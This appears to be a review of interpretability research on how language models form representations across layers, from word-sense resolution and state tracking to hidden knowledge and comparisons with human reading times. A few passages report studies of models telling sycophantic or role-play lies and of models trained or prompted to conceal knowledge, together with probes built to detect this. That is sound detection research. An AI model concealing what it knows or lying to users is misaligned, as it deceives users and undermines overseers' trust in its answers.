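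A back-patched vector also passes through some layers twice, so the extra processing might explain the gain. To test this, the researchers inserted the same copy at every layer between the lower and the higher one, which kept the layers in between from changing it. This frozen back-patching gave similar gains, except when the vector was copied into layers 2 and 4. Ordinary back-patching did better there, so extra processing does seem to help in those cases.

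As in the two-step tests, all of these gains are upper limits, because a pair counted as repaired if intervening at any of the layers tried made both answers right. If an intervention only made the model guess at random, one attempt would get a pair right 25% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

Lepori and colleagues partly address this with a baseline that adds random noise to the word's vector. With around 200 attempts per pair, accuracy rose only slightly, so small disturbances don't explain the gains. But the noise was only about 1% or 5% of the vector's size, while back-patching replaces the whole vector. A stricter control would run the same search with a high-layer vector from an unrelated word.

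The results for fixed combinations don't depend on a separate search for every question. Many of these combinations modestly improved accuracy on the ambiguous words, but none came close to 30 points. Lepori and colleagues suspect that different questions need different layers, which is plausible, but the search could also account for much of the gap. They found similar patterns in Llama-2-13B and Gemma-2-2B. These models probably do make some errors because they use a word before they have worked it out, but the tests don't show what share.

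### What the hypothesis leaves out

Lepori and colleagues exclude errors that come from missing knowledge. A model that has never learned that "bank" can mean the edge of a river won't benefit from more time.

Other errors occur even when the text already states the right meaning. Mozer and colleagues give a 2025 dialogue in which Gemini 2.5 Flash recommends footwear for Fred, who has driven to the bank with his fishing pole. Its reply mentions a river bank. The user then asks whether Fred is likely to find an ATM at this bank, and the model answers that it is highly likely. By then the phrase "river bank" was in the text, where the lowest layers could use it. The model still had to connect the "bank" in the new question to that phrase in time, and it may not have done so, but its slowness in resolving the first "bank" can't be the whole explanation.

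Mozer and colleagues add in a footnote that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models make this error much less often. They still consider it a sign of a fundamental limit. The constraint does apply to every ordinary transformer, but if newer transformers rarely make the error, the constraint can't be a serious obstacle to resolving a single word. Depth may help, because the window closed near the middle of both Gemma models, at around layer 10 of 26 and layer 20 of 42, which gave the larger one about ten more layers to resolve the word. Newer models also often reason in writing before they answer.

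### A state that moves up the stack

The constraint should matter more when a text changes the situation many times. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then keeps swapping the cups. If s(t) is the arrangement after move t, and x(t) is the move itself, then

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

A model that follows the moves one by one needs the previous arrangement, s(t−1), before it can compute the next, s(t), so it has to compute each arrangement in a deeper layer than the last. Mozer and colleagues describe the state as moving deeper with every step until the model runs out of layers. If each move takes one layer, a 12-layer model can follow 12 moves.

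A model can use fewer layers than there are moves if the moves can be combined without knowing the starting arrangement. One layer merges neighbouring moves into pairs, the next merges pairs into fours, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for a broad class of such problems with n steps. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

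Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They predicted what probes and activation patching would show for several procedures the models might use. The results matched the predictions for merging moves and gave no sign of step-by-step simulation. The number of moves for which a probe could read the arrangement grew roughly exponentially with depth. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then worked out the rest by merging. These models generally did worse on longer sequences. Accuracy dropped steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to the length used in training.

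After two layers of merging, a token's vector in these models holds the combined effect of the last four moves. This middle-layer vector is a rule for getting from one arrangement of the objects to another, rather than a record of an earlier arrangement. It doesn't yet show where the ball is, because it leaves out everything before those four moves. Li and colleagues trained the models specifically for this task, and they leave open whether models use the same procedure for situations described in ordinary language.

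### Sending results back down

A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, since even the lowest layers can use the written results. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written steps as the state that the model carries from one forward pass to the next. These steps need to contain only what the next pass requires, so they may leave out most of the computation that produced them. *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes repeatedly compressing rich internal states into single tokens as a drawback.

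Writing a result down also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number and respond to guesses. It picked 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower".

Another remedy is to run the same layers several times, which researchers call looping or recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes September 2026 news reports that Astra uses this method. Looping gives a model more steps per token, but Mozer and colleagues point out that it only postpones the problem. As long as the model processes all tokens in parallel, each new state still has to be computed at a greater depth than the last. The added depth may also be modest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computational depth of current frontier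 models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*.

The limit disappears if a high layer at one token can feed a low layer at the next. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tested such a design on sequences of swaps eight times as long as those in training. The model got the final arrangement right 97% of the time, compared with under 1% for an ordinary eight-layer transformer. When the model passed its state forward only once every four tokens, accuracy on sequences of 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. This is strong evidence that, for this task, the gain depends on passing the state from each token to the next.

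Such a model has to process its training text in order, which is much slower than handling all the tokens at once. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds a second stream, carried from token to token, to a model that is already trained. This model did better on competition maths and wrote shorter solutions, but training took about three times as much computation per token. On the main set of tests, its advantage disappeared when the standard model was given the same computation.

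Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. In Recirculation, Mozer and colleagues write a token's high-layer vector back into a lower layer. This resembles back-patching, but the layers are chosen in advance, so searching for the best layers for each question can't inflate the result. Ye, Hu and colleagues (*Write Back the Δ*, 2026) tested Recirculation on eight benchmarks with three Gemma and Qwen models, and it raised average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

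Their own method, ReFlux, sends back only the difference between the two vectors, which is what the layers in between have added. A small trained network chooses the layers. ReFlux raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 2.3 points, and by 4.7 points on two sets of multi-hop questions. It runs the model twice, so some of the gain could come from extra processing. A version that passes the difference to the next token needs only one run and still gained 1.8 to 2.1 points. It took 2% to 8% longer to generate text.

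The larger gain on multi-hop questions is what we would expect if the model normally computes some results too late to use them. But the improvements are small, so either late results cause few of the errors on such benchmarks, or these methods fix only some of the errors they cause.

### States assembled on demand

The model may put a state together only when a question requires it, rather than working it out and then using it too early or too late, as we have assumed so far.

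In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ended with "Box 1 contains the". At this last token in CodeLlama-13B, linear probes for which box held an object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in Box 1 were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

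The model also didn't seem to work through the changes to Box 1 in successive layers. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have become readable at lower layers than its final contents, but they didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once it reaches the question. They suspect that their results differ from those on shuffled objects because the instructions name each object, which lets the model retrieve it directly.

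A linear probe can miss a state in another format, so the low scores alone don't prove that the model has no overall picture of the boxes. The errors the model makes are better evidence. Tang and colleagues found that "remove" leaves a mark on the object's token that suppresses the object in later answers, whichever box the question is about. They predicted three kinds of error from this and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

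| Situation | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

The first situation is a little unfair, since a reader might assume the box number is a mistake and remove the hat anyway. The second has only one sensible answer, and both models often got it wrong. A model that kept an up-to-date list of each box's contents shouldn't make this error. Erasing the mark at the best layer restored the missing object in 73% of these failures in CodeLlama and 74% in Llama. The third situation hardly ever misled the larger model, so that model must somehow account for the order of instructions.

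In this task, a lens or probe applied before the question may find no complete answer because the model hasn't assembled one yet. "Bank" seems different, since its vector often encodes a single sense before any question is asked. This is possibly because a word's sense helps predict the next words in almost any text, while the contents of Box 1 matter only if the text returns to them.

Even when one token's representation contains a fact, the model may use the fact from another token instead. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined stories that introduce several people in turn. The tokens for each person also held a copy of the facts about the previous person. The model used this copy to answer questions about how adjacent people relate, such as who came after Alice. To answer whether anyone in the story was tall, it used only the original tokens, although a linear probe could also find the answer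 in the copy.

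## Do middle layers hold knowledge that the answer does not show?

A probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model's vectors even when the model answers wrongly. Researchers call this hidden knowledge, and it would be a clear case of a middle layer containing something that the output lacks. But the comparison can easily be unfair, since the probe may do better only because its task is easier. It usually picks one of two labels after training on many examples, while the model has to find the right words among all the texts it could write.

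A fair test scores the same candidate answers to the same questions in two ways. The internal score is computed from the model's vectors, and the output score is computed from its token probabilities. Knowledge is hidden to the extent that the internal score is better than the output score at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Ranking the same answers twice

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure how well a model knows a fact as follows:

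K = share of (right answer, wrong answer) pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. The candidates for Gemma-2-9B included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A tie counts as a failure. The table leaves out two of the wrong answers.

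| Score | "Volvo Buses" | "Volvo" | "BMW Group" | "BMW" | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of generating the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

For the second score, the prompt shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct.

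Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 such questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and chose its layer by testing every layer on a separate set, so the result applies to each model's best layer, not to middle layers in particular.

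The probe's K was higher than that of every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average it was 40% higher than the best output score's K, the same ratio as 0.70 to 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. The best output score always came from asking the model to check an answer, and this explains Llama's small gap. Some knowledge that seems hidden when a model writes an answer is therefore available when it judges one.

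On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. In these cases the reference answer may be the only candidate that came from a database rather than the model, which could have made it stand out. The probe's training reduces this risk somewhat, because the right answers it was trained on came from the model. Adding a wrong answer from the database, such as another author's name, would show how often the probe ranks an outside answer first even when it is wrong.

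The practical gain was modest. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 gave the right answer 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sample and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. The probe reached 32.0% when the reference answer was added wherever the samples lacked it, but this requires already having the answer.

### A verdict lost at the last step

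Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a more extreme case and then explained most of it away. They repeatedly gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on kinds of argument it had not been trained on.

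The researchers next looked at the model's output scores:

margin = score of "YES" − score of "NO"

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, which it was in all 1,200 cases. But the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one a margin of 2, the model answers "YES" to both, although a threshold of 3 would separate them. Without any training, the margin distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. A single threshold, fitted on other kinds of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

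Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to about 81% and the average margin moved almost to zero, while the order of the cases changed little. The examples seem mostly to have corrected the model's bias towards "YES" rather than improved its reasoning.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
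| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". In both larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin is about 0.01. A little knowledge does remain hidden, since the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 cases that the 4B model got wrong.

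In the smallest model, probes could barely read the verdict up to layer 4. Readability rose through the middle of the network and levelled off by layer 16. Part of this signal is unrelated to logic. A probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, because many of the altered conclusions are implausible by themselves. The best evidence that the model connects conclusions with premises comes from altered conclusions that keep the same words but swap who does what. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

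A threshold can't fix every failure. When the prompt asked for "A" or "B" instead of "NO" and "YES", the 4B model's margin ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards in one version. The model had apparently worked out the verdict but attached it to the wrong letter. On a task about following directions on a grid, the smallest model again always answered "YES". For long paths, both the probe (0.58) and the margin (0.54) separated the cases poorly. For short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, a wider gap than on the logic task.

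A badly placed threshold doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change it. The comparison between the probe and the output scores is still somewhat uneven, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. Training a small classifier on the output scores would make it more even.

### When probing and prompting get different information

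McGovern and colleagues report a much larger gap. They tested how well a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters could find parallel phrases in Latin sermons. Ranking the candidates using the model's vectors scored 0.93, while prompting the same model to rate them scored only 0.18. They conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but can't use it when following instructions.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the two methods didn't have the same information. The probes could use the closeness of parallel phrases in the text, while the prompts listed 20 candidates in random order to remove this cue. The prompted model also rated the right phrase above a wrong one in only 47% of pairs, slightly worse than chance, so it may not have been able to do the rating task at all.

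For stories with the same underlying plot, both methods scored about 0.35, and McGovern and colleagues take this agreement as support for probing. But the prompted model again ranked only 49% of pairs correctly. If guessing gives about 0.35 with both methods, the agreement may just mean that neither found anything. The task is feasible, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 on the same prompts.

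Answers that a model writes freely raise a further problem, because visible features of the text can predict correctness better than probes do. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten such features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model, while probes on its vectors reached 0.818. These models often fail by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without examining the vectors.

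### What survives the step to the output

A language model computes scores for its whole vocabulary from its last vector before it gives a one-word answer. There are many more scores than numbers in the vector, so the full set is normally enough to recover the rescaled vector it came from. This step therefore loses little information if someone can see every score, and the practical question is how few scores are enough to recover the vector.

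Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested this on three models that accept images. They showed them scenes with three to ten coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to questions such as whether the image contained a grey rubber cube. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the scene. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the object was present:

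| What the probe receives | Object's colour (%) | Object's size (%) | Average error in the number of other objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vector from the best layer | 85 | 89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62 | 81 | 1.13 |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" | 14 | 56 | 1.78 |
| Final scores for some 70 tokens | 85 | 81 | 1.27 |
| Guessing | 12 | 50 | 2.00 |

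The second row contains as many numbers as the fourth. The final scores are at least as informative as the tuned lens scores from all the layers about the object in question, and slightly less informative about the rest of the scene. Many of the questions name the colour, which makes it easier to recover, but the probes also recovered properties that the question didn't mention. With only the top 20 scores, which some companies let customers see, colour accuracy fell to between 37% and 48%, still well above guessing.

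So whether information counts as hidden depends on how much of the output an observer can see. An observer can barely tell the object's size from the scores for "yes" and "no", but can tell it quite well from 70 scores. This is different from a model knowing the right answer and giving a wrong one, because the model was not asked about the size.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Older work looked for a direction in the vectors that separates true statements from false ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) did this at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where the two groups were furthest apart. The classifier was right about 94% of the time, both on topics absent from its training and in telling lies from honest replies in role-play scenarios.

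They also explained why earlier probes had failed on statements containing "not". In their model, a statement's vector is roughly

vector = average for the topic + τ · g + τ · p · q

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g marks truth in general, while q changes sign with negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns approximately g + q. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along g − q, and the dot product of the two is ‖g‖² − ‖q‖². The probe therefore carries over if g is longer, fails if the two are equally long, and gets negated statements backwards if q is longer.

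*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such a reversal. Probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. A plausible explanation is that the early layers encode whether "Bhopal" and "India" belong together, and only later layers combine this with "not". If so, the early vectors contain one of the connections that determine whether the sentence is true, but don't yet encode whether it is true.

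Lies are even harder to detect with probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred between five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies. Probes trained on every type at once worked for all of them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than anything like belief.

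### Whose knowledge is it?

The main objection to all this work is that a probe trained on correct answers may supply the knowledge itself instead of reading it from the model. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights, and it cannot learn whom a particular person married from examples of other people's marriages. The facts in the study by Gekhman and colleagues must therefore come from the model, although the probe could have learned a general cue, such as what a guess looks like. The worry is greater with logic or grammar, because labelled examples can teach a rule that applies to new cases. Selectivity and similar controls help, but researchers have also tried to avoid the problem.

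*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) looks for hidden knowledge without using a labelled collection of truths. It adapts a forensic test in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method gives the model a question with several candidate answers and uses its internal states to determine which one it recognises as correct. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 when prompts or training had made models conceal what they knew. After unlearning, which is meant to delete knowledge from a model, it dropped to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. If the method were supplying the answers itself, it should have kept scoring well even then. But these models had been trained or told to hide their answers, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models fail to give answers they have.

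Another reply is to test a probe on data very different from its training data. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, without using human judgments of grammar. The probe then separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in standard tests of English grammar better than the model's sentence probabilities did, and the middle layers generally worked best.

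The English-trained probe also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for sentence probability. It can't have learned Chinese grammar from the damaged English it was trained on. On pairs where both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible, it did worse than probability, which suggests that it isn't just another measure of likelihood. Wang and colleagues therefore found a distinction inside the model that its probabilities show less clearly. But a sentence's probability isn't the model's answer when asked whether the sentence is grammatical, and they didn't test whether the model would get that question wrong.

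Interventions are the strongest reply, because they can show that the rest of the model can use the information. Villuri and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Park, Pyun and Jo that finds separate directions for knowledge and for prediction, and realigns them while the model answers multiple-choice questions. If this produces correct answers to questions the researchers didn't use to find the directions, the later layers must be able to turn the stored content into an answer. Researchers also recovered correct labels from GPT-J after disabling a few attention heads, which is evidence of the same kind. Villuri and colleagues changed only the threshold applied to the output, so their work doesn't show whether the small remainder of information that only the probe detects could affect the answer.

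### Settling on an answer before stating it

A model that writes out its reasoning can settle on an answer early in the text, well before the words that state it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this with questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write five lines and end with a verdict of "yes" or "no". After every token, they computed

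δ = log P(the text continues with "yes") − log P(the text continues with "no")

The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ is at least 2 in favour of its eventual answer, provided that answer stays ahead at every later token. When only the two answers are compared, a δ of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88% for the one ahead.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct committed to an answer 17 to 20 tokens before stating its verdict in three versions of the sum question, and 31 tokens before when comparing two sums. Its verdicts came after 37 to 54 tokens on average. In a replication with stricter rules for detecting the stated answer, the model still committed before stating its answer, but by fewer tokens. The model commits to its own answer, whether or not it is right. In eight of the comparison problems, it committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it, so early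 commitment does not show that the model knows the correct answer.

Committing to an answer early in the text also differs from settling on it at a middle layer. Each value of δ comes from complete forward passes, so it reflects what the last layer favours at that point in the text. A lens applied to layer 20 shows whether that layer already favours the last layer's prediction at the same token. A model could commit 20 tokens early and still need nearly all its layers at each token. Here, linear probes recovered δ best at around layers 20 to 22 of 36, so the preference was also readable well before the last layer.

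An early commitment doesn't mean the rest of the written reasoning is just for show. Once the text contains the sum, the verdict follows from it, and a human reader could predict it too. Zhang and colleagues tried to change the preference by adding steering vectors, but δ moved only slightly and the written answers didn't reliably change. A more direct test would alter the lines written after the commitment, for example by inserting a wrong sum, and check whether the verdict changes.

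## Do a model's layers follow the course of human reading?

People also reach an interpretation in stages, and psychologists can time some of them. A reader's eyes typically move on from a word after about 200 milliseconds, while a brain response associated with the word's meaning peaks at around 400. If a model's early layers resembled early comprehension, predictions from those layers should best fit the fast human measures, and predictions from later layers should best fit the slow ones. A model's incomplete representation of a word would then correspond to a reader's partial understanding of it.

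### Surprisal and reading time

Researchers make this comparison with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal = −log P(word | earlier words)

Surprisal is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A word with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 3.0 nats, and one with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly. Applying a lens at every layer gives layerwise surprisal. If "bank" has a probability of 0.1% at layer 4 and 5% at the last layer, its surprisal falls from 6.9 to 3.0 nats.

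The human data come from several kinds of experiment:

| Measure | What researchers record |
| --- | --- |
| Self-paced reading | Time until the reader presses a button to reveal the next word |
| Gaze duration | Time the eyes spend on a word before leaving it for the first time |
| Go-past time | Time until the eyes move past a word, including any looks back |
| Maze | Time to choose which of two words continues the sentence |
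| N400 | Size of a brain potential that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears |

The timing of a model's layers doesn't match the timing of human reading exactly. A model computes its prediction for a word at the token before it, so all the layers have finished before the model receives the word. Gaze duration starts only when the reader looks at the word. Layerwise surprisal therefore traces how the model forms an expectation of the word, rather than how it processes the word after receiving it.

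### Fast measures and early layers

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, computed surprisal at each layer of 30 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and compared it with 15 sets of human data. They first predicted each human measure from simple features, such as the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it. They then added surprisal from one layer and recorded how much the log-likelihood of the data improved. The table shows some of these improvements for the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000. Only values in the same row are comparable.

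| Texts and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 9.85 | 8.44 | 2.67 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.18 | 5.69 | 23.77 |
| UCL sentences, gaze duration | 22.11 | 22.83 | 6.53 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 56.86 | 22.77 | 22.58 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 6.66 | 6.48 | 10.36 |
| Filler sentences, Maze | 5.39 | 5.08 | 60.89 |

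Earlier layers generally fitted self-paced reading times and gaze durations better, and later layers fitted Maze times and the N400 better. A regression over all 23,154 combinations of data, model, lens and layer confirmed the difference. The Natural Stories rows are the strongest evidence, because the texts are the same and only the task differs.

The exceptions are large, though. Gaze durations on the filler sentences fitted the last layers best. The N400 on the UCL sentences fitted the first fifth of the layers best with the logit lens, but the last fifth with the tuned lens (37.11, compared with 11.31 for the first fifth). When Kuribayashi and colleagues tried further measures on the UCL sentences, including second-pass gaze duration and a later brain potential, they could not confirm that fast measures fit early layers best. They also question whether the difference between "fast" and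 "slow" measures reflects how long people take to process a word.

They also found that using the best layer of each model mostly removed or reversed a trend from earlier research, in which surprisal from larger models fit reading times worse even though larger models predict text better. Picking the best layer favours large models because they have more layers to pick from, but their advantage doesn't come from just a few layers, since typically about 80% of a large model's internal layers beat the best final-layer result in its family.

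Early layers may fit reading times because they use less context, rather than because they come first. The researchers found that surprisal from lower layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. Surprisal from higher layers resembles that of a large model using the full context. On the largest set of gaze durations, the best internal layer's advantage over the last layer was greatest for long, rare words, which large models predict more confidently than people seem to. A small model's final layer also fits reading times well, so a weak predictor can match human readers without being an early stage of a model's computation.

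### Difficult sentences

In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to revise that reading when they reach "fell". Such garden-path sentences slow people down far more than surprisal from a model's last layer predicts.

Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) studied hard constructions of this kind in *Dual Alignment between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*. Shallower layers again fitted natural reading better, but deeper layers better fitted the difficulty of these constructions, according to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), which extends layerwise surprisal to second-language readers. Riccio and Maturo (2026) report in *The Depth of a Prediction* that the change in the prediction between the first and last layers also helped explain self-paced reading times for garden-path sentences.

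This reversal is hard to reconcile with a fixed match between layers and moments in reading. If the speed of a measure determined which layers fit it, shallow layers should fit self-paced reading better for every kind of sentence. The amount of context a word requires is a better explanation. A bigram model uses only the previous word, so it gives "fell" the same probability after "barn" here as in a sentence where the barn is what fell. A layer that behaves like a bigram model will therefore miss the difficulty.

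It's also unclear whether explaining garden-path effects requires anything beyond surprisal. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) attributes them to a change in the reader's beliefs about grammatical structure, which can be large or small however predictable the word is. But *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned models on garden-path sentences to bring surprisal-based estimates closer to human reading times. Surprisal from these models captured the slowdown on held-out sentences and also fitted natural reading better. Ordinary final-layer surprisal can therefore account for the effect in a suitable model, which weakens the case for layerwise measures here. However, a theory that can be fitted to the data in this way is also harder to refute.

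### Competing answers

A person asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before settling on Springfield. Hu and colleagues call this competitor interference, and their clearest example is OLMo-2 13B, which switches from the bigger city to the capital. The study covered 18 language models and two vision models in six domains: recalling capitals, choosing between two possible capitals, classifying animals, inferring gender against a stereotype, judging logical arguments and recognising distorted pictures.

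In the five text domains, they used the logit lens to compare the right answer with a competitor at each layer l:

δ(l) = log P(right answer) − log P(competitor)

The "time to decision" is the first layer from which δ never falls below zero again. The "change of mind" is 0 if δ is never negative. Otherwise it is

change of mind = min(0, δ at the last layer) − lowest δ at any layer

Suppose δ is −0.5, −2, 0.5 and 1.5 at the successive layers of a four-layer model. Then the time to decision is layer 3 and the change of mind is 2.

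Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish, than for those without one, such as whether a salmon is a fish or a mammal. The change of mind did not follow this pattern for gender or logical arguments.

Word frequency could explain part of the result. "Chicago" is probably more common in training text than "Springfield", and "fish" more common than "mammal", so an early preference for common words would look like a preference for the tempting answer. In the comparison questions, the right answer tends to be the more common word, as with Paris and Marseille. Two domains avoid this problem because they always use the same pair of answers ("man" and "woman", or "valid" and "invalid"), so frequency gives the wrong answer no systematic advantage. Models still took more layers to decide in those domains, so frequency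 probably isn't the whole explanation. Repeating the capitals test with cities matched for frequency would help separate the effect of frequency from the effect of a tempting answer.

The second experiment compared the models with people in every domain except gender. For the capitals, the researchers logged each keystroke, including backspaces, as 56 participants typed their answers. For the animals, they used existing data on how far 108 people's mouse movements strayed towards the wrong category. The baseline predicted these measures from four properties of the model's final output, such as its entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), and all their interactions. Adding a measure that summarises all the layers improved the predictions in many cases, including when the baseline used a middle layer instead.

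Of the many combinations of model, layerwise measure and human measure, a good number explained almost nothing. Larger models explained more of the human data on choosing capitals and judging arguments, but less on classifying animals. In vision, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) similarly found that a model's internal processing predicted people's reaction times in judging shapes.

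Several of the layerwise measures don't depend on the order of the layers. The change-of-mind measure uses only the lowest value and the last one, so it would be the same if all the layers before the last were shuffled. The same is true of measures that sum a quantity over layers. If these measures improve predictions of human reading difficulty, that shows the middle layers contain something relevant to it, but not that people pass through the same states in the same order.

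### Resolution depth

Riccio and Maturo tested order more directly, by asking where in the stack each word's surprisal changes. In a model with L layers, let s(i) be the word's surprisal after layer i, with s(0) taken from the embedding. The resolution depth is

D = Σ v(i) · |s(i) − s(i−1)| / Σ |s(i) − s(i−1)|, where v(i) = (i − ½) / L

Both sums run from layer 1 to layer L. D is the average depth of the changes, weighted by their size, and always lies between 0 and 1. Here are two invented words in a four-layer model:

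| Word | Surprisal, from embedding to last layer | Changes | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved early | 10, 6, 4, 3, 3 | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.27 |
| Resolved late | 10, 10, 9, 7, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0.73 |

Both words end with the same surprisal after the same total change. If only the final prediction mattered to readers, D should add nothing.

The researchers computed D with the tuned lens for ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, on 81,957 words from eight English reading corpora. Six of the corpora contain eye-tracking data, for which the researchers mainly used go-past time, and two contain self-paced reading data. The baseline already included final-layer surprisal, entropy, the total change and the best single earlier layer. They fitted the regressions on part of each corpus and tested them on the rest.

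Words with a higher D took longer to read, and so did the words after them. Adding D for the current and previous word improved the log-likelihood by 0.26 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per word (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40, p = 0.001), which makes each observed reading time about 0.03% more probable on average. Final-layer surprisal for the same two words improves a simple baseline by 12.05 millinats. In GPT-2's best corpus, a typical difference in D was associated with reading times 0.6% to 1.3% longer on the word itself and 1.1% to 1.6% longer on the next one, or about 2 to 5 milliseconds for a word that takes 300 milliseconds to read.

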